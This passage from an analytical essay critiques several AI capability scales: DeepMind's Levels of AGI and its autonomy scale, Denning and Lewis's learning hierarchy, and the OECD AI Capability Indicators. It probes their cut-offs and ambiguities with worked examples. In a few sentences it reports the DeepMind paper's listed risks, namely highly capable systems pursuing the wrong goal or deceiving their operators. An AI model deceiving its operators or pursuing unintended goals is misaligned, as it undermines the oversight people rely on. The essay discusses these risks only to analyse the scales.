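| 2 | Supervised learning | A trainer supplies examples with correct answers | Neural network that names faces |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | The machine improves without a trainer | AlphaGo |
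| 4 | Multiagent interactions | Ability emerges from many agents together | HEARSAY, a speech recogniser |
| 5 | Creative AI | The machine creates without a human team | None in 2019 |
| 6 | Aspirational AI | The machine understands and is self-aware | None in 2019 |

Denning and Lewis call this grouping "scientifically quantifiable", but they don't prove any of its boundaries in the article. A proof would identify a function that machines above a boundary can learn and machines below it cannot. Such proofs exist for some simple machines. One example is a unit that multiplies two on-off inputs by weights a and b, adds the results, and fires if the total is greater than a threshold t. It can't learn to fire only when exactly one input is on. The unit stays silent when both inputs are off only if t is at least 0, and it fires for either input alone only if a and b are each greater than t. But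 then a + b is also greater than t, so the unit fires when both are on. A machine with a second layer of units can learn this function.

The article has nothing comparable. In the article's account, neither a thermostat nor a rule-based system learns, so learning power can't separate levels 0 and 1. *Hierarchy of Learning* (2020), a reader's letter in American Scientist, adds that level 0 machines may be able to implement any rule-based system.

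The boundary between levels 1 and 2 has a better justification. Builders of rule-based systems found that experts often couldn't explain what they knew, and a neural network can learn from examples that nobody can turn into rules. That difference matters in practice, but it doesn't establish that rule-based programs can't learn the same functions. The 2024 revision by Denning and Lewis describes all AI machines as Turing complete, meaning that with enough time and memory each could carry out any computation. A rule-based program could then follow the steps by which a neural network adjusts its weights, and learn whatever the network learns. If Denning and Lewis replied that such a program belongs at level 2, they would be defining the level by its method, and the claim that level 1 machines cannot learn those functions would be true by definition.

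Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in what people have to supply. AutoClass, another level 3 example, sorted 5,425 infrared observations without a trainer and, with one exception, agreed with the classes astronomers had already drawn up. Those astronomers could have used their classes to train a level 2 machine. The letter's objection to level 4 is that machines at lower levels can also take input from several agents. Levels 5 and 6 are goals, and Denning and Lewis say only that a machine may never reach them.

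Later versions changed the order. In 2023, Denning's *Can Generative AI Bots Be Trusted?* put reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) at level 3 and creative AI at level 4. The 2024 revision, according to a summary by the blogger jainmilan, in *An AI Learning Hierarchy*, has eight levels, with generative AI at 4 and reinforcement learning at 5. AlphaGo learned from rewards in games against itself, so it seems to have moved from level 3 to level 5 several years after it beat Lee Sedol. If the levels were ordered by learning power, such a move would require a new result about what these machines can learn.

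Denning and Lewis conclude that human intelligence may not be computable. The top levels of their hierarchy were empty in 2019, but this is weak support, since it shows only what engineers had not built by then. Denning still holds this view, and Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* announces a book in which he challenges the belief that intelligence can exist without a body.

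### What structural criteria gain and lose

A boundary based on structure can show why a system fails and what would help. Conscious Robots rates a robot program that imagines the results of its actions at level 4, and notes that it could score much higher if its builders added the ability to switch between tasks. A percentile would not have shown them what to add. Where the reason for the boundary is sound, as with memory and learned reflexes, there is also no number to adjust. The same is true of the boundary between driving Levels 2 and 3.

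The drawback is that the level is only as good as the theory behind it. Someone who doubts that machines must develop in the order that animals did has little reason to care that a model's lack of proprioception puts it at level 2. Changes in the theory can also change the levels of systems that have themselves stayed the same, as happened to Adaptive-Bot and AlphaGo.

Structural criteria are hardest to apply to commercial systems with undisclosed designs, because the standard ConsScale procedure requires internal inspection. A simplified procedure uses a detailed description of the design instead, but Conscious Robots warns that the resulting ratings are probably too optimistic. Even with full access to a language model, an assessor might not be able to tell whether it meets the criteria, because its abilities are spread across billions of learned numbers and no separate part is labelled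 as its model of other people. The assessor would probably have to infer that component from the model's behaviour, so the rating would depend much less on structure than it appears to.

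## Levels of AGI: six levels defined by human percentiles

An assessor rates a system on Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI by comparing its results with people's. The assessor doesn't need to know how the system works or settle questions such as whether a language model has a body, but every rating depends on which people the assessor chooses. The scale first appeared in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) presented it at a machine-learning conference in the paper *Position*, which they revised again in September 2025.

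The scale combines performance with generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance, and the scale divides it into just two categories, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. The examples in this table come from the paper and date mostly from 2023.

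| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
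| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI is at or above the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some. A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate because an unambiguous rating would need a standard set of tests, which they don't supply.

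### The six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The first is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so the system need not resemble a brain. The second is that both performance and generality matter. Morris and colleagues argued that breadth is not enough if a system can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct. They were replying to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGIs because they could attempt so many kinds of task.

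The third principle leaves out physical tasks but keeps metacognitive ones, so an AGI need not be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, a test that Gary Marcus had proposed. The fourth is that being able to do the tasks is sufficient, whether or not anyone deploys the system. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which a law could stop a capable system from doing. The fifth is that tests should use tasks people value in real life, even when these are hard to score. The sixth is that AGI should be defined in stages instead of by a single endpoint, and the paper cites the driving levels as a precedent.

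The paper's fourth principle is to rate systems by their potential, and its fifth is to use tests that approximate performance in use. These can lead to different ratings. DALL-E 2, for example, is Level 3 by its potential but perhaps only Level 2 in ordinary use. The paper doesn't settle which principle should take priority.

The sixth principle is useful even without a test, because people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often mean different things by the term, and the levels let them specify which meaning they intend. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI, OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, and several others, including co-author Shane Legg's, to Competent AGI. Someone who says a chatbot is Emerging AGI doesn't necessarily contradict someone who says it isn't Exceptional AGI.

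### The separate scale for autonomy

The paper has a second scale from 0 to 5, for how a person and an AI system share the work. The table's last column lists the capabilities that Morris and colleagues think make it likely that people could successfully adopt each arrangement.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable |
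| 1, Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, Collaborator | Both coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does some parts | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
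| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible but not necessarily desirable. Morris and colleagues expect a car with full driving automation to be a Level 4 or 5 narrow AI, but a driving instructor might want a car with no automation at all. The term "expert-level AI" is also ambiguous, because "Expert" is Level 3 on the performance scale and Level 4 on the autonomy scale.

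A narrow system usually has to perform better than a general one before a given autonomy level becomes practical. To work as a consultant, for example, a narrow AI would probably need to be Expert, while an Emerging AGI would be enough. The paper's explanation is that general systems are uneven, so an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or Expert at the task. This is plausible, but it suggests that anyone deciding how much autonomy to allow should look at the system's performance on that task and pay little attention to its overall level.

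At Autonomy Level 5, Morris and colleagues also assume that a fully autonomous system acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. Percentiles don't measure this. A system could perform at the 99th percentile on most tasks and still pursue the wrong goal, which they list among the risks at that level.

### Where AI begins and who counts as skilled

Level 0 is defined by the absence of AI rather than by performance. The calculator and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online service through which people do small tasks for pay, are both there because they aren't AI. That is a judgement about process, which the first principle excludes. The inconsistency does little harm, since few people need to rate a calculator. But it means the scale has five levels of performance plus a label for systems that aren't AI, and five is also the number given in the paper's conclusion.

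Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people, and every higher level compares it with skilled adults, which leaves a large gap. Someone who knows no Finnish can't translate a Finnish contract at all, so a program at the 30th percentile of professional translators is far more than "somewhat better" than an unskilled human. It must still be Level 1, because it hasn't reached Level 2. Level 1 therefore includes both programs that barely work and programs better than nearly a third of professionals. An AI system that does worse than an unskilled person seems to have no level.

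"Skilled" also needs a cut-off. For tests of English writing the requirement is fluency, a fairly low bar. In chess, the choice of cut-off can change a program's level. Suppose that out of 10,000 adults, 1,000 know the rules and 100 of those play in tournaments, and that a program beats 50 of the tournament players and everyone else. Compared with tournament players, it is at the 50th percentile and Level 2. Compared with everyone who knows the rules, it beats 950 of 1,000, so it is at the 95th percentile and Level 3. Compared with all adults, it would be at the 99.5th percentile, enough for Level 4 if the scale allowed that comparison.

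Restricting the comparison group makes sense, because nearly everyone is bad at nearly every specialised skill and a mediocre program would rank near the top of all adults. But the group has to be specified for each task, and the paper specifies it only for English writing.

### The 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles

Morris and colleagues give no reason for choosing 50, 90 and 99. The 50th percentile is the easiest to defend, because a system at the median does as well as a typical skilled adult, and Legg's earlier definition refers to the tasks that people can typically do. The other two look like round numbers. The share of skilled adults who do better than the system falls from a half to a tenth and then to a hundredth, but Morris and colleagues don't argue that one in ten matters more than one in eight.

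The paper predicts risks for its levels, but these predictions don't explain why the cut-offs sit where they do. It associates Expert AGI with job losses as industries become able to substitute machines for human labour. An employer, however, would compare a system's ability and cost with those of the person it could otherwise hire. A system at the 60th percentile that costs a hundredth of a salary might replace many people while still at Level 2, and one at the 95th percentile that costs more than a specialist might replace nobody. The paper also expects extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, to be most likely to emerge at Level 4 and above. This is a reasonable guess about very capable systems, but it gives no reason to set the threshold at the 99th percentile rather than the 97th.

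Like the age of majority, the cut-offs are conventions set within a sensible range, although the range for the upper two is wide. The number of levels is also a choice, since *How Far Are We From AGI* goes directly from "Embryonic" to "Superhuman" AGI. Level 4 has kept its cut-off but changed its name. Fortune (2024) reported it as "virtuoso", and the 2025 revision changed this to "Exceptional" because the researchers thought it described the capability better.

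A bigger problem is that the example placements don't always follow the cut-offs. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert (Level 3) because it makes better images than most people could draw. "Most people" means more than half of everyone, but Level 3 requires a system to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which here presumably means people who can draw. Morris and colleagues then deny it Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. These faults are good evidence about quality, but the levels are defined by rank among skilled adults, and nobody ranked DALL-E 2 against a sample of illustrators.

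Even with a sample of skilled adults, Level 4 would be hard to establish. If an assessor tests 100 people, the 99th percentile depends on a single person. Suppose exactly 1% of all skilled adults can beat a system. In a random sample of 100, there is a 37% chance that exactly one person beats it. There is also a 37% chance that nobody does, in which case the system would appear to beat all skilled adults. In the remaining 26% of cases, two or more people beat it, so it would appear to be at the 98th percentile or lower and receive Level 3.

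### Better than every human

Level 5 requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, so its cut-off is the best human performance. Testing more people improves the estimate of the median, but it can't show that the best person is in the sample. If 0.3% of skilled adults were better than a system, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If two million people had the skill, 6,000 of them could beat the supposedly superhuman system.

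Some tasks don't require sampling people, because competition already identifies the best. Chess and Go have rankings and championships, and a program that regularly beats the leading players is almost certainly better than everyone else. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument for AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins better than the world's top scientists. This approach works for contests and a few scientific problems, but not for giving advice or calming an angry customer, where no competition identifies the best people.

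The threshold for Level 5 can also change, because it depends on the best human performance. If a new player surpasses the old champion and then beats the program, the program drops from Level 5 to Level 4 without having changed. "Outperforms" also needs a definition when results vary. AlphaGo won its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, by four games to one. That result would rule out Level 5 if a program had to win every game, but might not if it only had to win the match. The paper places AlphaGo at Level 4 and AlphaZero at Level 5 but doesn't explain the difference.

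Easy tasks, by contrast, can make Level 5 (Superhuman) impossible to reach. If many people get full marks on a spelling test, no system can do better than they do unless the assessor also counts speed or cost. A general system has to reach its level on most tasks, so a test set with many tasks like this could prevent any system from being rated Superhuman.

The cut-off is very low for tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and they reason that any such ability outperforms all humans by definition. A program that correctly interpreted one whale call in fifty would therefore be Superhuman at that task, with the same percentile of 100 as a program that interpreted nearly every call correctly.

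"100% of humans" could mean each person separately or people working together. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a newer DeepMind paper, led by Legg and Marcus Hutter, that sets the threshold for superintelligence at what tens of thousands of experts achieve in ten years. Level 5 requires much less on any one task. A system might outperform every individual chemist and still achieve less than a large research institute.

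### What "most tasks" means

The largest gap in the scale is the lack of a rule for combining tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count, what proportion of them a system must pass, and whether some should be compulsory. They do not propose a benchmark because they consider the work very complex and think it should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. They also argue that no finite list could cover everything a general system might do, so they want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for adding new tasks.

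The paper gives different answers about what proportion of the benchmark a system must pass. It allows an assessor to assume, for practical purposes, that a system which passes the majority of the benchmark has the corresponding generality. A few lines later it predicts that the required percentage will be very high, though probably not 100%. It also says that finding tasks which people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level, which, read literally, comes close to requiring 100%.

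Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and at the 40th percentile on the rest. Assume that a skilled adult at the 40th percentile does at least as well as an unskilled person, so the system meets Level 1 on every task.

| Level | Share of tasks on which it qualifies | If the pass share is 50% | If the pass share is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | 100% | Reached | Reached |
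| 2, Competent | 60% | Reached | Not reached |
| 3, Expert | 60% | Reached | Not reached |
| 4, Exceptional | 0% | Not reached | Not reached |
| Overall rating | | Level 3, Expert AGI | Level 1, Emerging AGI |

Depending on the pass share, the same test results make the system either an Expert AGI (Level 3), which the paper associates with economic disruption, or an Emerging AGI (Level 1), the same class as the chatbots of 2023. At a pass share of 60% it is still Level 3, and at 61% it is Level 1. It is never Competent (Level 2), because none of its results fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

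The list of tasks matters as much as the required share. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the system does well on 60, including 30 programming exercises. If the testers decide that these 30 are really three tasks with ten variations each, the system does well on 33 tasks out of 73, or 45%. It now fails even the 50% rule and drops from Level 3 to Level 1, although its test results and the percentile cut-offs are the same. Such changes would be routine with a living benchmark.

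Leaving the pass share open is defensible in a position paper. A number chosen before anyone had built the benchmark would have had little basis, and the researchers point out that people are generally intelligent without doing equally well at everything. But without a set share, two careful assessors could use the scale correctly and disagree by two levels. DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, avoids the need for a pass share by comparing each system with the human distribution one ability at a time.

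### Placing real systems

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on getting facts right. They therefore classed the models as Emerging AGI overall. The September 2025 revision keeps the judgement and its original date, so it isn't evidence that they tested newer models and reached the same conclusion.

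Later writers have repeated the placement in different forms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, apply it to systems of around 2024. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that current systems are "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level. The second version probably arose because language models appear twice in the *Levels of AGI* table, as Competent narrow AI for a few tasks and as Emerging AGI overall.

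At least one of the 2023 reasons should be reexamined. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that a DeepMind model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That performance is hard to describe as only somewhat better than an unskilled human's, but such models also made mistakes on elementary questions. The model's level in mathematics depends on whether the assessor treats olympiad problems and elementary ones as one task or two.

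Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that AGI had not arrived and was probably five to eight years away. He didn't place any system on this scale, but he said that models are "kind of frozen" after training and need to learn continually from experience. The scale's definition of a general system includes learning new skills. If that task were compulsory, a frozen model might fail to reach a level however well it did on other tasks, but the failure would hardly matter if it were one task among hundreds.

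The consultancy Forrester uses "competent AGI", the name of one of DeepMind's levels, to mean something different. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* cites the success of a model called Astra on the ARC-AGI tests, which had long been hard for AI systems but not for people, as a sign that competent AGI is arriving. This is the first of Forrester's four stages, and it requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and to carry out related tasks over several days. DeepMind's level requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and has no criterion for supervision. A system could therefore meet Forrester's definition and still count as narrow AI on DeepMind's scale.

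### Five grades of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing systems into only narrow and general. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind too, so the criticism comes partly from within the company. In their work on governing AI agents, they argue that nobody can reasonably forecast an agent's impact without knowing how narrow or general it is. They propose five grades of generality, with a zero for a system that can't do anything, and apply them to four systems.

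| Grade | Range of tasks | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that use different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

The grades distinguish between systems that the DeepMind table groups together. The table classes both AlphaGo and a self-driving car as narrow, although AlphaGo plays one board game and the car has to steer, navigate and respond to pedestrians. AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, would presumably be G.2, because that grade's description mentions board games. At the upper end, the grades separate a chatbot that works in several domains from a system that works in most domains.

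Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades don't solve the problem of "most tasks", however. G.4 sets the share at a majority, but they don't list the domains to count or define how well a system must do in them. G.1 and G.2 require "mastery", while G.3 requires only that an agent "operate successfully". A system that writes mediocre poetry, code and legal advice could meet or miss G.3, depending on the assessor's standards. That may be why ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same grade.

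Morris and colleagues could reply that they define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target performance. That range can vary by degrees, and the two columns only simplify it. The system in the worked example reaches Level 1 on 100% of tasks, Levels 2 and 3 on 60%, and Level 4 on none. Those shares describe both its breadth and its performance without a pass mark, though someone would still have to choose the tasks. The paper already recommends something close to this, which is that developers publish the mixture of levels each model reaches.

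### The 2026 audit of AGI definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined whether prominent definitions of AGI could settle a public dispute about whether a particular system qualifies. The paper rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria. The DeepMind scale rates high for treating generality as essential and for being explicit about autonomy. It rates partial on how easily assessors could turn it into a test, how precisely it specifies the human comparison, and whether its rules would keep the same meaning over time.

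The partial marks are easy to support because the paper describes what a benchmark should be like without providing one, and its percentiles need further specification before an assessor can apply them. By contrast, Aguilera Briones gives another definition high marks on testing and comparison. That definition uses established psychological tests and compares systems with well-educated adults.

The high mark for generality is more doubtful. The audit's rule gives it to definitions that either fix a structure of domains in advance or require success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for. Morris and colleagues have no fixed list of domains. The audit gives OpenAI's definition only a partial mark because whoever applies it has to choose the occupations, and whoever applies Morris and colleagues' definition has to choose the cognitive tasks in the same way. The best defence of the high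 mark is that a general system must be able to learn new skills and that testers can add unfamiliar tasks, but the paper leaves open whether they must include any.

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and acknowledges that other assessors still need to apply the method independently, so the marks are best read as one informed reader's judgements. They also depend on the purpose of the audit, because a vocabulary for discussion can be vaguer than a rule for deciding disputes. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language, but they also wanted clear criteria for policymakers and regulators, so the standard used in the audit is one they sought themselves.

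The concern about revision is partly about who controls the scale. Google DeepMind employs the scale's designers and also builds systems that the scale rates. Aguilera Briones notes this but doesn't infer that self-interest determined the Emerging rating, which put Google's own Bard and Gemini on the lowest level for AI. The 2025 name change was harmless, and a footnote explains it. But if the researchers lowered the cut-off for Expert from the 90th percentile to the 85th, some systems would move up a level, and the paper has no procedure for deciding whether their earlier ratings should change.

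## The OECD AI Capability Indicators: five levels described by experts

In June 2025 the OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales with five levels each. Unlike Google DeepMind, the OECD sells no AI systems, and it wanted policy makers to be able to check technology companies' claims independently. The scales cover vision; manipulation (handling objects); robotic intelligence; language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; and metacognition and critical thinking. The OECD's later technical report adds a draft scale for consciousness.

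Level 1 covers problems that AI systems solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages. A system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD rates abilities rather than tasks because a modern economy contains thousands of work tasks, and most need several abilities at once. It chose five levels mainly so that people outside the field could follow progress. It compares AI with people because human abilities change slowly, whereas a benchmark with no human comparison can soon be out of date.

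The OECD gives AI systems no overall level, but it suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A system's lowest level would decide whether it met this benchmark, so a single level 4 would disqualify it.

### How the experts wrote the levels

According to the OECD's executive summary, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. For each field, a group of experts identified what makes tasks difficult and used this to describe five levels. The OECD wanted neighbouring levels to differ in kind and not just in score. On the manipulation scale, for example, a level 1 robot can move cereal boxes from known positions in a warehouse. At level 2, a robot can pick up toy blocks from a table, at level 3 it can set the table for a meal, at level 4 it can unload a dishwasher, and at level 5 it can help a person get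 dressed.

The levels are criterion-referenced, but the evidence behind them varies widely. According to the OECD, the language group sampled half of about 40 types of language task and looked at major benchmarks for each. The vision group examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. It also rated 32 component skills, using published research, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. Manipulation had 11 benchmark tasks, none of which covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. The creativity group had no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples.

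Two groups worked differently. The knowledge, learning and memory group rated systems by analysing their design, much as ConsScale does. The metacognition group estimated how much metacognition each question in three benchmarks required, then compared language models' results with those estimates. The ADeLe scales apply this approach to many more abilities.

A system has to show an ability dependably before it is rated at the corresponding level. The executive summary uses the phrase "accurately and consistently", and the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* uses "consistently and reliably", but neither specifies a success rate. Experts might therefore disagree about whether a robot is reliable if it unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything 95 times out of 100.

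The OECD also gives two standards for how much of a level's description AI must meet. In the overview, a system needs "most aspects" of the level. In the methodology chapter, AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, although any particular system may lack some. The two standards would be consistent if several systems together covered every aspect. But the OECD rated language at level 3 because of large language models, which it said lacked some aspects of that level.

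The methodology chapter contains no vote, average or other rule for settling disagreements between experts. Where tests were missing, the experts used their own judgement, and reviewers' comments led to refinements. The robotic intelligence group sought consensus through workshops and interviews. Critics can dispute an OECD level or the evidence cited for it, but there is no calculation whose steps they could dispute, as there is in the 1954 method for setting pass marks. The OECD acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its ratings, and it plans a monthly survey of experts, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists.

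### Six abilities in one language level

The language scale combines six dimensions: command of meaning, the forms of language a system handles (such as text and speech), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. The following table paraphrases the levels, where a "corpus" is a body of text from which a system draws its knowledge.

| Level | Meaning | Forms and languages | Knowledge and reasoning | Learning |
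|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords | Text only, one language | None | Only rules that people write |
| 2 | Produces correct grammar | Two forms, best-resourced languages | One corpus, basic problem solving | Retraining, perhaps with a new design |
| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right | Most forms, a variety of languages | Several corpora, some logic and social reasoning | Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model |
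| 4 | Interprets context appropriately | All forms, many languages, including some with little data | Knowledge on the scale of the web, complex analysis | Continuous, with new versions needing no major redesign |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour | Real-life settings, any language from a small sample | Up-to-date knowledge, critical thinking | Lifelong, with no separate training periods |

A model can advance in one column without advancing in the others. A developer can add languages by collecting more text without improving the model's reasoning, and learning during use may require a different design.

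Suppose a system is at level 5 for meaning, number of languages and knowledge, level 4 for forms of language and reasoning, and level 3 for learning. If "most aspects" means more than half of the six dimensions, the system is at level 4, because it reaches level 5 on only three. If a level requires all six, the system is at level 3. If its developer then improves its reasoning to level 5, the system stays at level 3 under the second rule but moves up to level 5, the level for full human equivalence, under the first, even though it still can't learn from its conversations. The OECD doesn't say whether its experts counted dimensions or gave some of them more weight.

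Similarly, the published ratings for social interaction place both GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is much worse at solving social problems. Someone choosing between them for a care home would need to know these differences, which the shared level doesn't show.

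### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, so they describe the best systems of that time. Each rating covers the whole field, so the system it is based on differs from one scale to the next.

| Scale | Rating | Systems behind it | Main obstacle to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Weak reasoning, false statements |
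| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, AIBO | Limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs that follow formal rules | Problems stated in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Adapting work to its context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning through interaction |
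| Vision | 3 | The most advanced vision systems | Large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Multi-step tasks, working with people |

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD explains as an indirect result of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained difficult at the upper ones, so most ratings were bound to fall near the middle. If the same experts had built the scales in 2015, they would presumably have needed more room for problems that were unsolved then, and might have put the achievements of 2024 at different levels.

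Some ratings also depended on how much weight the experts gave to a particular fault. Language models tend to state false information, or hallucinate. On the language scale, the experts put these models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and chose level 3 because the models had most of the other abilities it describes. On the problem-solving scale, the models could handle problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the experts judged them too brittle for that level because of hallucinations. Both decisions are defensible, since an error may well do more damage in a solution than in a conversation, but a reader couldn't have predicted either from the rule about "most aspects".

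The OECD rated vision at level 3 because that was the highest level at which it found robust performance. Half of the 120 applications were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, and three were at level 4. If the OECD had used the level of the typical application instead, it would probably have rated vision at level 2.

### The ratings and the systems of 2026

The OECD planned the first update of its indicators for early 2026. That June, its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of occupations but showed no revised ratings. The 2024 ratings took account of an early preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The OECD left the agents released in 2025 for the next edition.

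The reasons for the old ratings may not hold for newer systems. In problem solving, the first three levels depend heavily on how a problem is stated. Level 1 problems are fully specified, level 2 problems use the usual concepts of their field, and level 3 problems come in everyday terms that the system has to turn into a structured model. The obvious evidence from newer systems is the gold medal that a Google DeepMind model won at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are very hard, but they are stated in precise mathematical language, so the medal shows exceptional skill at the kind of problem found on levels 1 and 2. A system could earn level 3 with much easier mathematics if it dependably worked out what an informally worded question meant.

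The experts objected to rating language models at level 3 because the models were brittle. Models have improved so much since 2024 that a higher rating now seems likely. The OECD would still have to check how often they fail on simple problems, which the medal doesn't show.

The rating for knowledge, learning and memory has probably remained more accurate. Level 4 requires a system to learn step by step through interaction with the world and with other agents. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis described models as "kind of frozen" after training, which suggests that they still lacked this ability. A new version of a model can know much more than the previous one and still be at level 3.

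On the metacognition scale, a system's rating depends on whether the assessor uses the levels' descriptions or their examples. The level 5 description requires a system to manage trade-offs between goals and decide when to delegate, improve its own skills or give up. The example is an assistant that must find a computer file with a name related to an eclipse and email it to someone called Jason. An AI agent with access to the files and the email account can attempt this now, and it would be surprising if good ones usually failed. Some systems may therefore already be at level 5 by the example, though the description requires much more. The level 1 example, a robot that must work out whether it can cook a lactose-free vichyssoise and how long this will take, looks harder than the level 5 example.

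### Why level 3 in vision may not match level 3 in language

Each group of experts divided its own field into five levels, and no common measure of difficulty connects the scales. For example, hallucination disappears at level 5 on the knowledge scale. Critical thinking first appears at level 5 on the language scale, but level 3 of the metacognition scale requires critical evaluation of one's own knowledge. Solving hallucination would therefore remove an obstacle to level 5 on the first two scales and to level 3 on the third. The OECD acknowledges that the groups had different views about how hard hallucination would be to fix and says that future versions may need to harmonise those views.

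The top levels don't match either, although they all stand for human equivalence. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as people do, and level 5 in manipulation means matching a skilled person. In creativity it means matching world-class creators, for example with an internationally bestselling autobiographical book. The language scale requires the ability to learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data, and the social scale requires unlimited social memory. No human has either, so no human would meet a benchmark for human-level general intelligence that required level 5 on all nine scales.

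The middle levels have a further weakness, because they depend partly on benchmarks that researchers make harder as systems improve. The OECD says that the level on the language scale corresponding to performance on a task may change when the benchmark does. Suppose a translation system scores 85% on a test that experts associate with level 3, then 55% on the harder test that replaces it. If the experts associate the new test with level 3 as well, the system may lose that level without having changed. If they move the new test to level 4, the system can keep its level 3, but they must record which version of the test belongs to which level.

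The OECD could answer that the descriptions define the levels and the benchmarks are only evidence. This is a good answer when a description is specific, as with the robot that unloads a dishwasher. It is weaker for words like "advanced" or "nuanced", because assessors may rely on the current benchmark to interpret them.

The OECD plans to address some of these problems. It wants to make the human comparisons more consistent, or vary them deliberately, and to set up a regular process for updating the ratings. It also intends to identify levels that lack adequate tests and to begin work on new tests in 2027. Better tests would make each rating more dependable, but they wouldn't show that a level on one scale equals the same level on another. The OECD would need a common unit, such as percentiles, to show that.

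### From AI levels to occupations

In May 2026 the OECD published an exposure measure that compares AI's levels on all nine scales with the levels that occupations require. It produces an AI Capability Gap index for each occupation. A low gap means AI is close to having the abilities the work needs, so the occupation is more exposed. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the measure is not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology.

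Digital Watch calls the result a "total gap index", which suggests a sum. Suppose that it is the simplest kind:

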